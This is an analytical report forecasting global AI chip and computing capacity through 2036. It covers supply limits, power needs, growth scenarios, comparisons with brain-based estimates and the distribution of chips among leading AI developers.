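The supply of advanced logic chips may be the most important limit in the 2030s. AI companies have obtained more of these chips by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but they can't keep doing so once they use nearly the whole supply. AI 2027 assumes that total production capacity grows about 15 percent a year. If AI chips start with a 12 percent share of that capacity and their total area grows 1.65-fold a year, they will use all of it around 2031. If their area grows 1.85-fold a year, which is closer to the recent pace, they will reach that point around 2030. Shortages would begin earlier, since phones need chips too.

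After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as companies build new factories. AI 2027 predicts that wafer supply will slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If speed per unit of chip area still improves 1.35-fold a year, the computing capacity sold each year would grow 1.7-fold instead of 2.2-fold.

TSMC's own forecast is higher. In January 2026 it predicted that its AI revenue would grow by 55 to 60 percent a year until 2030, and in July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the rate was getting "stronger and stronger" (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If a dollar of this revenue buys 30 percent more computing each year, the amount of computing added annually would roughly double every year. At the forecast rate, TSMC's AI revenue in 2030 would be about twice its total revenue today.

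It isn't clear that TSMC is building enough for this. The company will invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect $75 to $90 billion in 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October results. That would be an increase of 20 to 45 percent, while its customers' budgets have been growing 70 percent a year. TSMC has reason to be more careful than its customers, because it would be left with empty factories if demand collapsed. Wei joked in July that he can't find the true demand by adding up his customers' forecasts, even though each customer is truthful about its own needs.

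TSMC sent a team to the United States to check data centre construction and power supply, and it also examines its customers' finances. It concluded that demand would exceed supply even after allowing for these limits, and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it is also investing its own money on that assumption. In the near term, chips and memory therefore look like a tighter limit than electricity, the reverse of the order in the 2024 study.

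### Construction times and permits

Larger projects take longer. Renting a few hundred chips takes hours or days, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a new data centre, two to three for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in a developer's investment adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished product.

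Nobody knows what the returns on AI will be, so Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps of about tenfold and look at the returns before taking the next one. Some economic models recommend investing everything at once, including one that puts the best amount to invest in AI today at $25 trillion. But when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If investors expand in steps, longer lead times delay each step and slow growth. When Epoch AI made this argument in 2025, OpenAI had the use of over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

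So far, companies have committed money without waiting for the returns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Google had signed purchase commitments worth $924 billion by the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. Meta has arranged to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029. With these contracts, companies have already ordered a good part of the hardware for the next few years, so a fall in confidence would take time to affect how much is installed.

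Construction delays are easier to find. By June, work had begun on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026). Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes up to two years. Epoch AI accepts that developers could shorten lead times, for instance by applying for permits before they have the money, but doubts that this would be enough to prevent a slowdown.

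Permits can also add years. Reviews under the main US environmental law took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Other electricity users may object too. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, and two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs. Residents who worry about noise, water or their electricity bills can slow a project at planning hearings or in court. Such opposition mostly changes where companies build, and would slow the growth of the world's total computation only if many regions refused projects at the same time.

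### How the forecasts have done so far

AI 2027's forecast, from April 2025, is the easiest to check because it gives figures for each year.

| | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | 20 million |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion |
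| Stock at the end of 2027 | 100 million | |

The forecast has turned out slightly low, although it sounded aggressive when it was published. The stock would only need to roughly double during 2027 to reach 100 million by the end of the year, and if it grew 2.5-fold it would reach about 130 million.

Spending has exceeded AI 2027's forecast by much more than the stock of computing capacity has. Companies seem to be paying more for each unit of capacity than forecast, as they would if chips and memory were in short supply. Part of the difference may also be spending on buildings and power equipment for chips that haven't arrived yet.

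Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* assumes that past trends continue unless there is a clear reason for them to stop. It projected that the stock would grow 2.3-fold a year, and the latest figure is about 2.6. The 2024 study instead added up suppliers' plans, then estimated what share one developer could obtain. Besides power and chips, it examined two limits that apply only to single training runs: the supply of training data and the "latency wall", a minimum time that every training step takes, however many chips work on it. Neither would stop companies from buying more chips for other purposes. The study's conclusion that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030 still looks reasonable, though its figures for AI's power supply were too cautious.

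All these forecasts, and Dell'Oro's, were too low in at least one important respect. That is a reason to doubt predictions of a slowdown within the next year, but a much weaker reason to doubt *Slowdown After 2028*, whose main prediction can't be tested yet. The essay's idea of what is affordable already looks dated, since Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, more than the $140 billion that seemed barely possible for a single system in 2028. But the essay argues that spending has to stop growing this fast at some point, not at a particular figure, and higher spending now brings that point closer.

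### After 2030

Most of these studies stop at 2030, and hardly any evidence covers the years up to 2036. One exception is a theoretical analysis, cited in *AI in 2030*, that found room for at least a further fiftyfold improvement in AI hardware. An improvement of that size would take about 15 years at 30 percent a year and nearly 12 at 40 percent, so physical limits need not stop progress before the end of 2036. Engineering problems could still slow it earlier.

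The best available test of the other limits is to extend the trends and see which becomes impossible first. *AI in 2030* projects that AI will use about 1.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030 if its demand grows 1.6-fold a year. Six more years at that rate would take it to about 5,300 terawatt-hours, or around 15 percent of the total. Supplying that much would require an enormous but conceivable amount of construction. If AI's demand doubled every year instead, it would exceed all other uses of electricity combined by 2036.

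Growth in AI spending has to slow a great deal before 2036, regardless of how many power stations and chip factories are built. AI capital spending is about $1 trillion a year, already almost 1 percent of world output. If it kept growing 70 percent a year while world output grew 5 percent a year, including inflation, AI would take about 10 percent of world output in 2031 and all of it in 2036.

The opposing view is that AI will enlarge the economy enough to pay for its own expansion. Demand has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and had reportedly almost reached $45 billion by May. *AI in 2030* estimates that doubling the output of half of all remote-work tasks would raise GDP by 7 to 10 percent. Worldwide, that would be about $8 to $11 trillion a year. Even if companies could spend all of it on hardware, hardware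 spending that started at $1 trillion a year and grew 70 percent annually would reach that amount in four to five years.

The hardware would also need to earn its cost back fairly quickly. Google says that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which last six years, and the rest goes to data centres, which last between seven and forty years. Assuming the buildings last 20 years, each trillion dollars invested loses about $125 billion in value a year. If spending grew 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, the yearly loss would reach about $1.3 trillion, and payments from customers would have to cover that as well as electricity and any profit. If the trend in *AI in 2030* continues, the leading AI developers would have revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Advertising and ordinary cloud services would cover part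 of the difference, since the same investment also supports them.

A single large gain in productivity wouldn't be enough. Once AI spending stops rising as a share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. Sustaining 70 percent annual growth in spending would then require the world economy to grow 70 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent today after inflation. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers have been expanding their computing capacity fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can no longer increase that share, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. AI could also help directly, by designing chips or running robots that build data centres faster, but nobody has shown this on the necessary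 scale.

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on such a transformation. If AI proved valuable enough for its share of world output to rise gradually to 10 percent by 2036, and the economy kept growing 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, spending would grow about 34 percent a year. If price-performance also improved 30 percent a year and chip factories kept up, the computation added each year would grow about 1.7-fold annually. That is much slower than today's 2.5-fold growth, but well above the 1.3- or 1.4-fold growth that would remain if investors stopped increasing their spending.

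## How many operations does the hardware deliver, now and by 2036?

Multiplying four numbers turns a stock of chips into a yearly count of operations:

operations per year = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds in a year

At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating. An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and a year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed around the clock, the result is:

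16 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year

This happens to be the size of the training run that Epoch AI's 2024 study expected to be feasible by 2030. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would have needed a year to complete it.

### How wrong the figure could be

Only the number of seconds is certain. Changing the other assumptions, with the same 16 million H100-equivalents, gives these totals:

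| Assumptions | FLOP per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation, no downtime | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, but 8-bit arithmetic | 4.0 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, but 20% utilisation | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, but 60% utilisation | 3.0 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, but chips idle 30% of the time | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 16-bit, 20% utilisation, idle 30% of the time | 0.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 8-bit, 60% utilisation, no downtime | 6.0 × 10²⁹ |

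The 8-bit figure is closer to current practice. According to Epoch AI, developers now widely use 8-bit formats for inference, and the major labs use them for training too. The 16-bit figure is more conservative and easier to compare with older training runs, most of which used 16-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides some evidence on utilisation. It models how fast Nvidia chips can run a large language model, and fits its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model with downloadable weights. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed in the stages limited by arithmetic, and 30 percent of their peak memory speed in the stages limited by memory. Tests like these keep the chips busy, whereas a real service has quiet hours and broken machines. An average utilisation of 40 percent is therefore plausible, but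 the true figure could be well below it.

The lowest and highest totals in the table differ almost ninefold. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year grows that much in less than two and a half years. For a forecast about 2036, the uncertainty in the conversion matters much less than the growth rate, because it moves the date at which the world reaches a given total by only a little over a year in either direction.

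If recent growth continues, companies will have sold about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Around 11 million of those sales will come in the last quarter of the year, so if chips start running three months after they are sold, about 42 million will be running by then. The same formula then gives 5.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year.

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million, compared with the roughly 33 million that extrapolated sales had reached by then. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so 44 million probably overstates what was running.

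The figure of 5.3 × 10²⁹ is also a rate at one moment. The number of operating chips grew from 16 to 42 million during 2026, so they did fewer operations over the whole year, about 3.4 × 10²⁹.

### Why equal counts can mean unequal work

A total in FLOP counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have the same 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI counts each as about 2.53 H100s. In 4-bit arithmetic, however, a rack of 72 B300s does 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and a rack of B200s does 0.72 × 10¹⁸, a 50 percent gain that an 8-bit count doesn't include. Always using each chip's fastest format would count a loss of precision as growth, because 4-bit numbers are much less exact than 16-bit ones.

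Memory causes larger errors. A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers it has already fetched, and its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can fetch per second, often limits it before its arithmetic speed does. This happens mainly when a language model writes its answer, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the chips have to read its weights from memory again for every token.

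Epoch AI considers an example in which Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, runs on a rack of 72 B200s. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each reading produces one token for every user the rack is serving. With 200 users, fetching the stored text of their conversations adds about 0.1 milliseconds. The arithmetic for all 200 tokens takes no more than 0.1 milliseconds, so the rack's arithmetic units would be idle about nine-tenths of the time.

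When processing a user's question, by contrast, the model can handle thousands of tokens at once. The chips read the weights from memory only once for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Operators therefore have the chips process new questions while their memory is busy with other users' answers. With questions of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the rack reaches its arithmetic limit at about 870 simultaneous users. Below that number, chips with faster arithmetic and the same memory would produce no more tokens.

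Software can also get more output from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights less often. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, a gain that is not included in a count based on peak speed.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much output can vary between systems with the same peak speed. In tests published in November by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips handling 1,536 requests at once produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user. The same type of system handling only five requests produced 804 tokens a second, or about 161 for each user. Total output differed about 61-fold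 because the operator gave up total output for faster replies in the second case.

The right balance between arithmetic and memory depends on the job. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, finds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth varies substantially between uses such as chatting and operating a computer. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, often has to keep a long record of those steps in memory.

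Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, shows how much the two measures can differ. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to about 15 percent of an H100's but gave it slightly more memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's data therefore counts an H20 as 0.15 H100-equivalents, although it can generate answers about as fast as an H100 when memory bandwidth is the limit. At the typical price of $12,000, buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, more than three times the price of a real H100. They had few alternatives, but they also got memory bandwidth that the H100-equivalent count leaves out.

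To deal with these problems, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index compares chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Its unit is the GB300, Nvidia's system built around the B300. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

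It would be a mistake to extend that advantage over ten years, which would multiply the 2036 total by another 300. Useful capacity can grow faster than arithmetic speed only until arithmetic becomes the limit again. Epoch AI made this point in a May analysis using slightly older trends. Memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold, and in the long run the slower of the two determines how fast capacity grows. The 4.6-fold figure also covers only one year and one kind of work. The operation count is therefore the better basis for a ten-year projection, although it may well understate the growth in useful capacity over the next few years.

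### Three scenarios for the end of 2036

The stock at the end of 2036 depends mostly on when spending stops growing quickly. Three scenarios cover most of the range. All three start with 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, 33 million of them that year.

With frozen spending, companies buy the same dollar value of chips every year, and each dollar buys 30 percent more speed than the year before. Sales in 2027 are then 33 million × 1.3, sales in 2028 are 33 million × 1.3², and so on. The ten years add up to:

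33 × (1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3¹⁰) ≈ 33 × 55.4 ≈ 1,830 million

Including the original 53 million, the stock is about 1.9 billion, or 35 times the 2026 stock. If chips last only five years, about 1.4 billion remain, or 27 times the 2026 stock.

This scenario is sensitive to how fast chips improve. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, the stock would be about 100 times as large if spending were frozen. But most of the recent gain came from one change of chip generation, because performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. The older 30 percent trend covers more generations and is a safer assumption for ten years.

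With a slowdown after 2030, the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year for four years and then 1.5-fold a year for six:

2.5⁴ × 1.5⁶ ≈ 39 × 11.4 ≈ 445

Growth of 1.5-fold is a little less than AI could sustain if its share of world output rose gradually to 10 percent by 2036.

If growth continues unbroken at 2.5-fold a year, the stock will be about 9,500 (2.5¹⁰) times as large after ten years. Retirements hardly change this figure, since only about 1 percent of the stock would be more than five years old.

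Converting these stocks into operations with 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent utilisation and the same three-month delay between sale and use gives:

| | Frozen spending | Slowdown after 2030 | Unbroken growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock compared with the end of 2026 | 35 times | 445 times | 9,500 times |
| H100-equivalents sold | 1.9 billion | 24 billion | 510 billion |
| FLOP per year at the end of 2036 | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 2.7 × 10³² | 5.1 × 10³³ |
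| Total FLOP, 2027 to 2036 | 7 × 10³¹ | 6.3 × 10³² | 5.5 × 10³³ |
| Share of that total done in 2034 to 2036 | 63% | 74% | 94% |

Most of the decade's operations happen in its last three years, even if spending stays flat. If growth continues without interruption, 2036 alone accounts for 60 percent of them. When a quantity more than doubles every year, the latest year's amount is larger than that of all earlier years combined.

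The computation available to a new method therefore depends heavily on when the method is discovered. At the end of 2030, capacity would be about 39 times today's level if growth had continued until then, and about six times if spending had been frozen since 2026. It would reach thousands of times today's level only near the end of the period. The largest totals also depend on growth in the later years, which forecasters know least about. If growth continued until the end of 2033 and then stopped, the stock in 2036 would be one-sixteenth of the figure in the table.

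### The electricity check

Unbroken growth would need an impossible amount of electricity. If chips do 40 percent more work per watt every year, their efficiency improves about 29-fold in ten years. A stock 9,500 times as large would then need about 330 times as much power (9,500 ÷ 29).

Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the state of New York. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI would need about 9,900 gigawatts at the end of 2036, while the world's power stations currently produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Even if AI used only 11 gigawatts today, it would need more than the world's present output by then. The chips in Epoch AI's first published total already needed more than 10 gigawatts.

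The assumed efficiency gain may be too high. According to the specifications in Epoch AI's sales data, matching the 8-bit speed of one H100 takes 700 watts on an H100 and about 554 watts on a B300, which Nvidia began selling nearly three years later. Efficiency improved by 26 percent in total over that period. The gain is much larger if the B300 uses 4-bit arithmetic, but developers can't keep halving the number of bits for another ten years.

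If growth continued unbroken, efficiency would have to improve about 85 percent a year to keep AI's demand to about 600 gigawatts in 2036, roughly a sixth of what the world now generates. Even the fiftyfold improvement in AI hardware that a theoretical analysis considered possible would leave AI needing 5,700 gigawatts. Unbroken growth is therefore more useful as an upper bound than as a forecast.

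The slowdown scenario also requires a lot of power. Its needs rise about tenfold by the end of 2030, to roughly 300 gigawatts, and reach about 460 by the end of 2036. The 2036 total is conceivable, at 13 percent of present world electricity output, but adding 270 gigawatts in the first four years would be difficult. *AI in 2030* projected that AI would use only about 1.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, and 300 gigawatts is about 8 percent. If power can't grow that fast, the stock in 2036 will be smaller than 445 times today's, unless growth stays higher in the early 2030s to compensate.

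If spending were frozen, electricity would hardly be a constraint. Together, each year's new chips would use less power than the previous year's, because energy efficiency improves faster than sales of computing capacity grow. Once companies began to retire old chips, AI's total power demand could fall.

### Compared with training runs

The largest known training run is small next to these totals. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings identifies it as the run for Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The summary predates the largest data centre now in operation, and developers often keep their training figures secret, so larger runs have probably happened, but a rough figure is enough for this comparison. At the end of 2026, the world's operating AI chips could together repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over eight hours.

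A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as large, would occupy all those chips for about 138 days. At the end of 2030, after four more years of 2.5-fold annual growth, it would use 1 percent of a year's operations. If spending were frozen from 2026, it would use about 5 percent. The world will therefore have enough operations for such a run in all three scenarios, but gathering enough of them in one project will be harder. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice as large as today's largest data centre, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Finishing the run in 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic would take about eight sites of that size.

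Training runs can't keep growing at their recent rate of fivefold a year through 2036 either, because additions to the stock of AI chips are growing only half as fast. Grok 4 used about 0.4 percent of all the operations that AI chips did in 2025. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, that share would double annually, and by 2033 a single run would use every AI chip in the world for the whole year.

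### Compared with the human brain

In 2020, Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares several methods, one of which counts signals between nerve cells. The brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between these cells, together carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals each second. If it takes 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

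Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the 16-bit peak speed of one H100, is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips running at the end of 2026 match about 17 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. At the end of 2036, they would match about 8.5 billion, or one for every person alive, with a slowdown after 2030, and about 700 million with frozen spending.

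The number of brain-equivalents depends on how much computation a brain's work takes. The slowdown scenario provides 85 million if it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and 850 billion if it takes 10¹³. Both figures also depend heavily on having the right software. Carlsmith estimates the hardware that would suffice for somebody who already knew how to program it, and warns that creating the software may be very hard.

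The number of chips needed also depends on memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100,000 gigabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. A computer that had to store a separate number for every synapse would need far more chips than the operation count suggests, though it could run many copies of the same mind from one set of stored numbers. Byrnes, who guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough for human-level AI, evidently expects the right software to need much less storage. The two views differ by a factor of a thousand or more in the number of chips, and neither can be tested until somebody writes the software.

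### Compared with a lifetime and with evolution

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used six biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

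The smallest anchor is a human lifetime of learning. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest is evolution. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals that lived alongside them did roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP over about a billion years. That is roughly the product of 10²¹ tiny animals alive at any time, about 10⁴ FLOP/s for each nervous system, and 10¹⁶ seconds or more. The other four anchors fall between these extremes. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent.

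AI developers have already passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much computation, and the chips running at the end of 2026 together do 10²⁴ FLOP about every minute. World economic growth has still stayed at around 3 percent a year. Either AI trained with today's methods learns much less from each operation than a child does, or the difference between them comes from something other than the amount of computation.

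The evolution anchor is out of reach. The total for 2027 to 2036 would fall short of 10⁴¹ by a factor of about 160 million in the slowdown scenario and 18 million with unbroken growth. The anchor assumes the algorithms of 2020, so better ones could narrow the gap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2036, the same result would take 43 million times less computation. Unbroken growth would then just reach the anchor, but the electricity check rules out that scenario. It is also doubtful that gains in training language models would apply to a simulation of evolution.

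The best-known attack on the whole approach is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that biology and engineering use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would use that figure to predict when people will build human-level AI. He also pointed out that forecasts based on the brain have a poor record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing speed to predict human-level machines by around 2010.

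This objection is persuasive against using the anchors to set a date, but weaker against using the evolution anchor as a loose upper limit, which was one of Cotra's aims. If natural selection could produce intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, a designer who knows what to look for should need less. Even that limit isn't secure, because the estimate counts only the animals' nervous systems, and simulating enough of the world they lived in might take more computation than simulating the animals.

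In 2022, two years after the original forecast, Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. This was partly because AI that automated research might be transformative before it could do everything a person can, and such AI might take less computation to train. The date moved by ten years while the biological facts behind the forecast stayed the same, so the biological numbers constrained the date only weakly.

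### In what sense the totals are very large

The world's AI chips will have done about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in total by the end of 2026, most of it in that year. Over the next ten years, AI chips would do more than 100 times as much if spending stayed frozen, and well over 1,000 times as much if growth slowed after 2030.

They are also large for any single developer that wants to try something new. With frozen spending, a company that had 1 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2036 could repeat the Grok 4 training run about once a day. In the slowdown scenario, it could do so about 15 times a day. A researcher there could try hundreds of variations a year of an experiment that only the richest developers could attempt in 2025.

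But if Cotra's estimate is even roughly right, a search as blind as evolution would still need millions of times more operations than these totals, so somebody would have to find a far more efficient method. Nobody knows how much computation that method would need. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and 445-fold growth covers fewer than three of them.

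## How much of the installed capacity could be turned to something new?

By the end of 2026 about 42 million H100-equivalents will be running, and nearly all of them will already be in use. A company that discovers a new method will have to take chips from other work, rent them from an owner willing to give them up, or wait for new ones. How quickly it can do that depends mostly on who controls the chips and how much revenue they already bring in.

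### Who uses the chips

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had access to 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers, which are these three and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that this could run about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, assuming OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. OpenAI also reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the prices then. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, but a single Amazon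 campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million is plausible.

Google and Meta are harder to estimate. They own about a third of the world's AI capacity, but they use much of it to choose advertisements and videos for their users or, in Google's case, to serve cloud customers. Google says about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. Some of that half serves customers who pay to use Google DeepMind's models, and some of the other half has nothing to do with DeepMind. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses 46 percent of Google's operating chips, with a range of 32 to 67 percent.

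Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the estimates in September. The last column compares them with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating at the time:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
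| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent. If only 12 million H100-equivalents were operating, their share would be about half. But the figures for Google and Meta would then fall too, because Epoch AI subtracts chips those companies own but haven't installed. The rest probably goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

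This leaves the leading developers room to grow faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's example, the top two developers start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, to 27 percent after one year, 47 percent after three and 84 percent after five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, its recent pace, the two companies would hold all of it in less than three and a half years.

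OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of installed capacity at the end of 2025. If both quadruple their capacity in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, they will end the year with about 28 percent. A company can reassign its own chips without negotiating, so this concentration would make it easier for a leading developer to switch to a new method. But an outsider with a good idea would find less capacity left to rent.

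### Are any of the chips idle?

Idle chips would be the easiest to redirect. Epoch AI's figures for each developer don't show how many chips are idle, because they count every chip available to the developer, whether or not it is in use. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's newest chips could produce and compared that with how much text people seem to want.

The calculation covers the 3.4 million Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems that had been sold by the end of 2025. They made up about 40 percent of the world's capacity. It assumes that all of them run the trillion-weight Kimi K2.6, that each answer is 1,000 tokens long, and that every user receives at least 35 tokens a second. The result depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it answers:

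| Length of the request | Typical of | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General use | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long coding sessions | 0.5 billion |

Current traffic looks small compared with this capacity. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. The Blackwell chips could generate that many at the two shorter request lengths, even if all of them were output tokens. The count probably includes the text that users send, as Google's figures very likely do. In that case, a model of Kimi's size could handle all the traffic with 3 to 8 percent of the Blackwell chips, depending on request length.

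But demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the chips' capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and other providers has grown about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, traffic would fill all the Blackwell capacity in roughly two and a half to three and a half years. If capacity instead grew 4.6-fold a year, as it does for AI agents, this would take longer but still happen.

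Programmers alone could use up this capacity sooner. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. There are roughly 30 million software engineers in the world, and just under half of them used AI daily in 2025. If those daily users each used between 1 million and 25 million output tokens a day, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion a second. At the longest request length, the Blackwell chips could supply 500 million a second.

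These are all rough stand-ins for demand. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of today's tokens comes from large models rather than small ones, which take far less computation. A shift to smaller models may have made the tenfold growth in traffic possible. Demand also depends on price, so a shortage would lead to higher prices and rationing.

In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models began reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made sessions use up their allowance faster at peak times and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on compute at RAND's centre for AI and security, told the magazine that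 companies would currently rather limit everybody's use than raise prices. A customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, so a provider can't keep charging a flat monthly fee without limiting heavy use.

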